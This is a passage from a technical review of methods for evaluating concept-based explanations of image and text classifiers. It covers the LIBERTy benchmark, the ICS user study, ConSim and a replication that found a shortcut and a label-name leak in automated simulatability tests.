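4. Have GPT-4o write a second text from the new values, with the same template and author facts. It always picks the most probable next word, so the writing adds no randomness.

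One of the three datasets contains interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts workplace violence. The other two contain medical forum posts and job applicants' personal statements. The texts average over 300 words, and each dataset has about 1,000 pairs.

In one published pair, a male nurse in a psychiatric department becomes a female nurse in intensive care. The department changes because it depends on gender: it equals 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise, rounded to a whole number. This nurse's race is coded 0, and gender changes from 1 (male) to 0 (female). If the noise is 0.7, the result falls from 1.6 to 1.1, which round to 2 (psychiatric) and 1 (intensive care). The equation for violence includes 0.5 × (gender + department), so the risk falls by 0.5 directly and by another 0.5 through the department.

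The individual effect in LIBERTy is therefore a total effect, whereas many concept scores measure a narrower effect and can differ from the total even when computed correctly. For example, the contribution of stripes at the penultimate layer measures their effect with all other coefficients held fixed. If removing the stripes from a photograph also made the network detect less of a horse-like body, the logit would fall by more than this contribution.

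### Scoring local and global explanations

For local explanations, Toker and colleagues use two measures. The *error distance* is the average of three distances between the explanation and the individual effects on all class probabilities, which are sensitive to direction, size or both. *Order-faithfulness* measures only whether the explanation ranks the effects correctly. If changing the department raises the probability of physical violence by 0.3 in one text and changing the age raises it by 0.1, the explanation must give the department the higher score for that class. The scores may be on any scale, and random scores would give the right order about half of the time.

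For global explanations, they rank the concepts by average effect and count the pairs that the explanation puts in the same order. To compute a concept's average effect, they average the effect of each possible change to the concept over texts, sum the absolute values across classes, and then average over the changes. Opposite effects in different texts can therefore cancel, as in a signed mean of contributions.

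Toker and colleagues also report each concept's mean absolute individual effect, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel. They list the three most important concepts by average effect for three cases. In each case, ranking by mean absolute effect gives the same three concepts in the same order, so cancellation did not affect the top of those rankings.

They compared eight methods on five models, three of them fine-tuned on the generated data:

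- *Counterfactual generation* asks a language model to rewrite the text with the concept changed.
- *Matching*, in five versions, finds similar texts that already have the new value. The versions differ in how they measure similarity.
- *LEACE* erases the concept from the model's activations, as far as a linear method can detect it.
- *ConceptSHAP* scores a set of concept directions, which here come from TCAV's linear classifiers.

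LIBERTy includes ConceptSHAP and TCAV only in the global test because Toker and colleagues regard both as primarily global methods, which measure a concept's influence across a dataset. ConceptSHAP usually gives one number per concept, while the local test requires a separate answer for each text and each change. This restriction is a choice, since TCAV computes a sensitivity for every input before it counts signs, and Abraham and colleagues had tested versions of both methods locally. LIBERTy takes only the directions from TCAV, so it does not evaluate TCAV scores themselves.

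### What LIBERTy found

These are averages over the datasets:

| Method | Local error distance | Local order-faithfulness | Global order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching, sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
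| Matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactual generation | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| LEACE (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP (fine-tuned models only) | – | – | 0.41 |

Matching with a fine-tuned encoder did best on all three measures. Part of its advantage may come from the encoder's similarity to the model being explained. The encoder is a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and the error distance was 0.16 when the explained model was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o.

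Every method scored on both measures did at least as well on the global one, but this does not prove that global explanations are more accurate. The local measure compares individual changes within one text, while the global measure compares whole concepts after averaging, which removes much of the noise.

ConceptSHAP's rankings were no better than random. A random ranking of seven concepts orders half of the 21 pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The best matching method reached 0.87 on the same fine-tuned models, so the restriction to those models does not explain ConceptSHAP's low score. But ConceptSHAP's ranking can differ from a ranking by effect on the output, as the film reviews showed.

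Language models' rewrites had outperformed matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because people wrote CEBaB's reference texts, and language models edit texts much as people do. In LIBERTy, a rewrite also has to reproduce changes in other concepts that follow from the causal model, but the language model doing the rewriting has no access to that causal model.

The reference effects are themselves imperfect, because GPT-4o writes the second text from scratch and incidental changes in wording also count as effects of the concept. In the nurse interviews, changing any of the seven concepts moved Llama-3.1's predictions by 0.21 to 0.23 on average, which looks more like a reaction to rewording than to seven different concepts. All five matching methods had a local order-faithfulness of only 0.50 to 0.56 for this model, possibly because there was little true order among the concepts'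 effects.

LIBERTy's comparison leaves out the methods that compute contributions along concept directions or from extracted concepts, so it does not show whether ICS, for example, predicts individual effects better than TCAV's sensitivities do.

### The ICS user study

Schrouff and colleagues recruited 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether an image network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". All participants received basic information about the network, such as its accuracy and examples of its training images. Of the 78, 27 saw no explanations. Another 28 saw a global explanation, which showed the distribution of ICS over zebra images for six concepts, such as "striped", "animal" and "savannah". The remaining 23 saw the global explanation and each picture's ICS values while they were guessing.

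Participants also said whether they would label the picture "zebra" themselves. If at least 80% gave the same answer, the researchers took it as the correct label.

| Pictures | No explanation | Global | Global and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Network right (19) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Network wrong (11) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| No agreed label (10) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

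The first group's published overall accuracy is higher than its accuracy on each kind of picture, which is impossible for an average. This probably does not matter, because the third group's gain is large. That group's members also agreed with one another much more about what the network would answer. Their average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60, compared with 0.35 without explanations and 0.28 with only the global one.

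The global explanation may have slightly reduced accuracy (p = 0.03 before correction for multiple tests). The drop of 0.04 is less than two pictures per person, and everyone saw the same 40 pictures, so a different selection could have reversed the difference.

The task also favoured local explanations, because each question was about a single picture and many pictures were edge cases, such as a cross between a donkey and a zebra. A summary of typical zebra photographs is of limited use for these, as Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge. Such a summary might be more useful for a question about the whole class, such as whether the network would recognise fewer zebras if none had stripes.

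A more serious problem is that ICS values can reveal the answer. If the zebra probability stays near zero from the baseline to the picture, every concept gets a value near zero. This happened for the donkey–zebra cross, which the network did not label "zebra". The instructions also told participants that positive values make "zebra" more likely. A participant could therefore do well by answering "zebra" whenever a few values were clearly positive, without learning how the network works.

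No group saw local explanations alone, so the study cannot show whether the global explanation contributed to the 0.82. Some participants said they had used the global explanation to weight the local values, giving a positive value for "animal" more weight than a negative one for "color". Others doubted that the six concepts covered everything relevant, and that values near zero meant the network would not answer "zebra".

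### Language models as the predictors

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human participants with language models, mainly GPT-4o-mini. This made it possible to test over 20,000 combinations of dataset, classifier, concept method and prompt. The classifiers worked on text, such as short biographies labelled by occupation.

In each test, the language model first reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, a global explanation. It then reads 20 texts with the classifier's answers and, in some conditions, local explanations. Finally, it predicts the classifier's answers for 20 new texts without any explanations, since these could reveal the answers. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts, so a predictor cannot do well just by giving the correct labels.

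The concepts come from the penultimate layer, and each appears in the prompt as the words that activate it most. A concept's local importance is gradient times input. Its importance for a class is the maximum of this value over the texts the classifier assigns to that class.

The maximum can hide concepts that count against a class. With NMF, a concept with a negative weight contributes at most zero. In the earlier zebra example, water has a mean contribution of −1 but a maximum of 0, the same maximum as a concept that has no effect.

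Explanations made no significant difference when the prompts used real class names, apparently because GPT-4o-mini could classify the texts without them. They clearly helped when labels such as "Class_0" replaced the names. NMF ranked first overall, ahead of sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, while PCA and a related method ranked below prompts without explanations.

Local explanations did not seem to help a language model that already had a global explanation. This result differs from the user study's, but the two studies were also designed differently. The user study's participants saw local explanations of the pictures they were judging, whereas the language model received them only for the learning examples and had to infer which concepts each new text contained. ConSim also has no condition with local explanations alone.

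### A shortcut and a leak

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a replication that shares some authors with ConSim, casts doubt on what these scores measure. It used newer language models as predictors, on a partly different set of datasets and classifiers. Its ranking of concept methods was broadly similar to ConSim's. With real class names, three of the four language models predicted slightly better with explanations, and the fourth predicted worse.

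On several datasets, a language model given only the task description and the class names matched more than 70% of the classifier's answers. Half of the test texts were ones the classifier got wrong, so always giving the correct label would match 50% of its answers. Reaching 70% requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors, so the same texts appear to mislead both the language models and the classifier.

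The content of the explanations often made little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method gave a concept that counted towards "dentist", described by words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another method gave a concept made up of academic words that counted against "dentist". Predictions were 71.2% accurate with either method. Explanations helped most when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance".

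Hiding the class names creates a different problem. The researchers tested a trivial explanation with one concept per class, named after the class. From it, the language model learns that "Class_0" means "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons, yet this explanation beat every real concept method. A method can therefore rank highly in this setting because its concepts reveal the class names. In ConSim's sample prompt, one NMF concept is described by "attorney" and "lawyer" and another by "nurse" and "nursing".

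These experiments used language models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make more use of the explanations.

### Where the two kinds of test disagree

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers and still be wrong about what the model uses. Suppose a network recognises zebras only by their stripes and answers "zebra" for 50 of 100 photographs. Grass appears in 45 of these and in 5 of the other 50. A person who believes that the network uses grass will guess 90 of the 100 answers correctly. An intervention test that added or removed grass would expose the mistake, because none of the network's answers would change. A prediction test with photographs of zebras in stables would also expose it, but only if the researchers thought to include them.

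Conversely, an explanation can describe effects accurately but still fail a prediction test because people cannot use it. This may have happened with the global explanation in the user study. ICS had matched the known effects in the artificial bar images, so the problem may have been the task or the presentation.

Some tests instead compare explanations with human expectations. Aysel and colleagues, for instance, measure how closely a concept's weights across classes match annotators' judgements of which classes have the concept. If a network relies on watermarks, an accurate explanation of it would do badly on such a test.

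The user study and ConSim do not show whether local or global explanations are more useful, because both tested local explanations only in addition to global ones. A fairer experiment would split participants into four groups that receive local explanations, global explanations, both or neither. The local explanations would cover only the learning examples, as in ConSim. Participants would then predict the network's answers for new images and how those answers would change if someone removed a concept from one image or from every image of the class.
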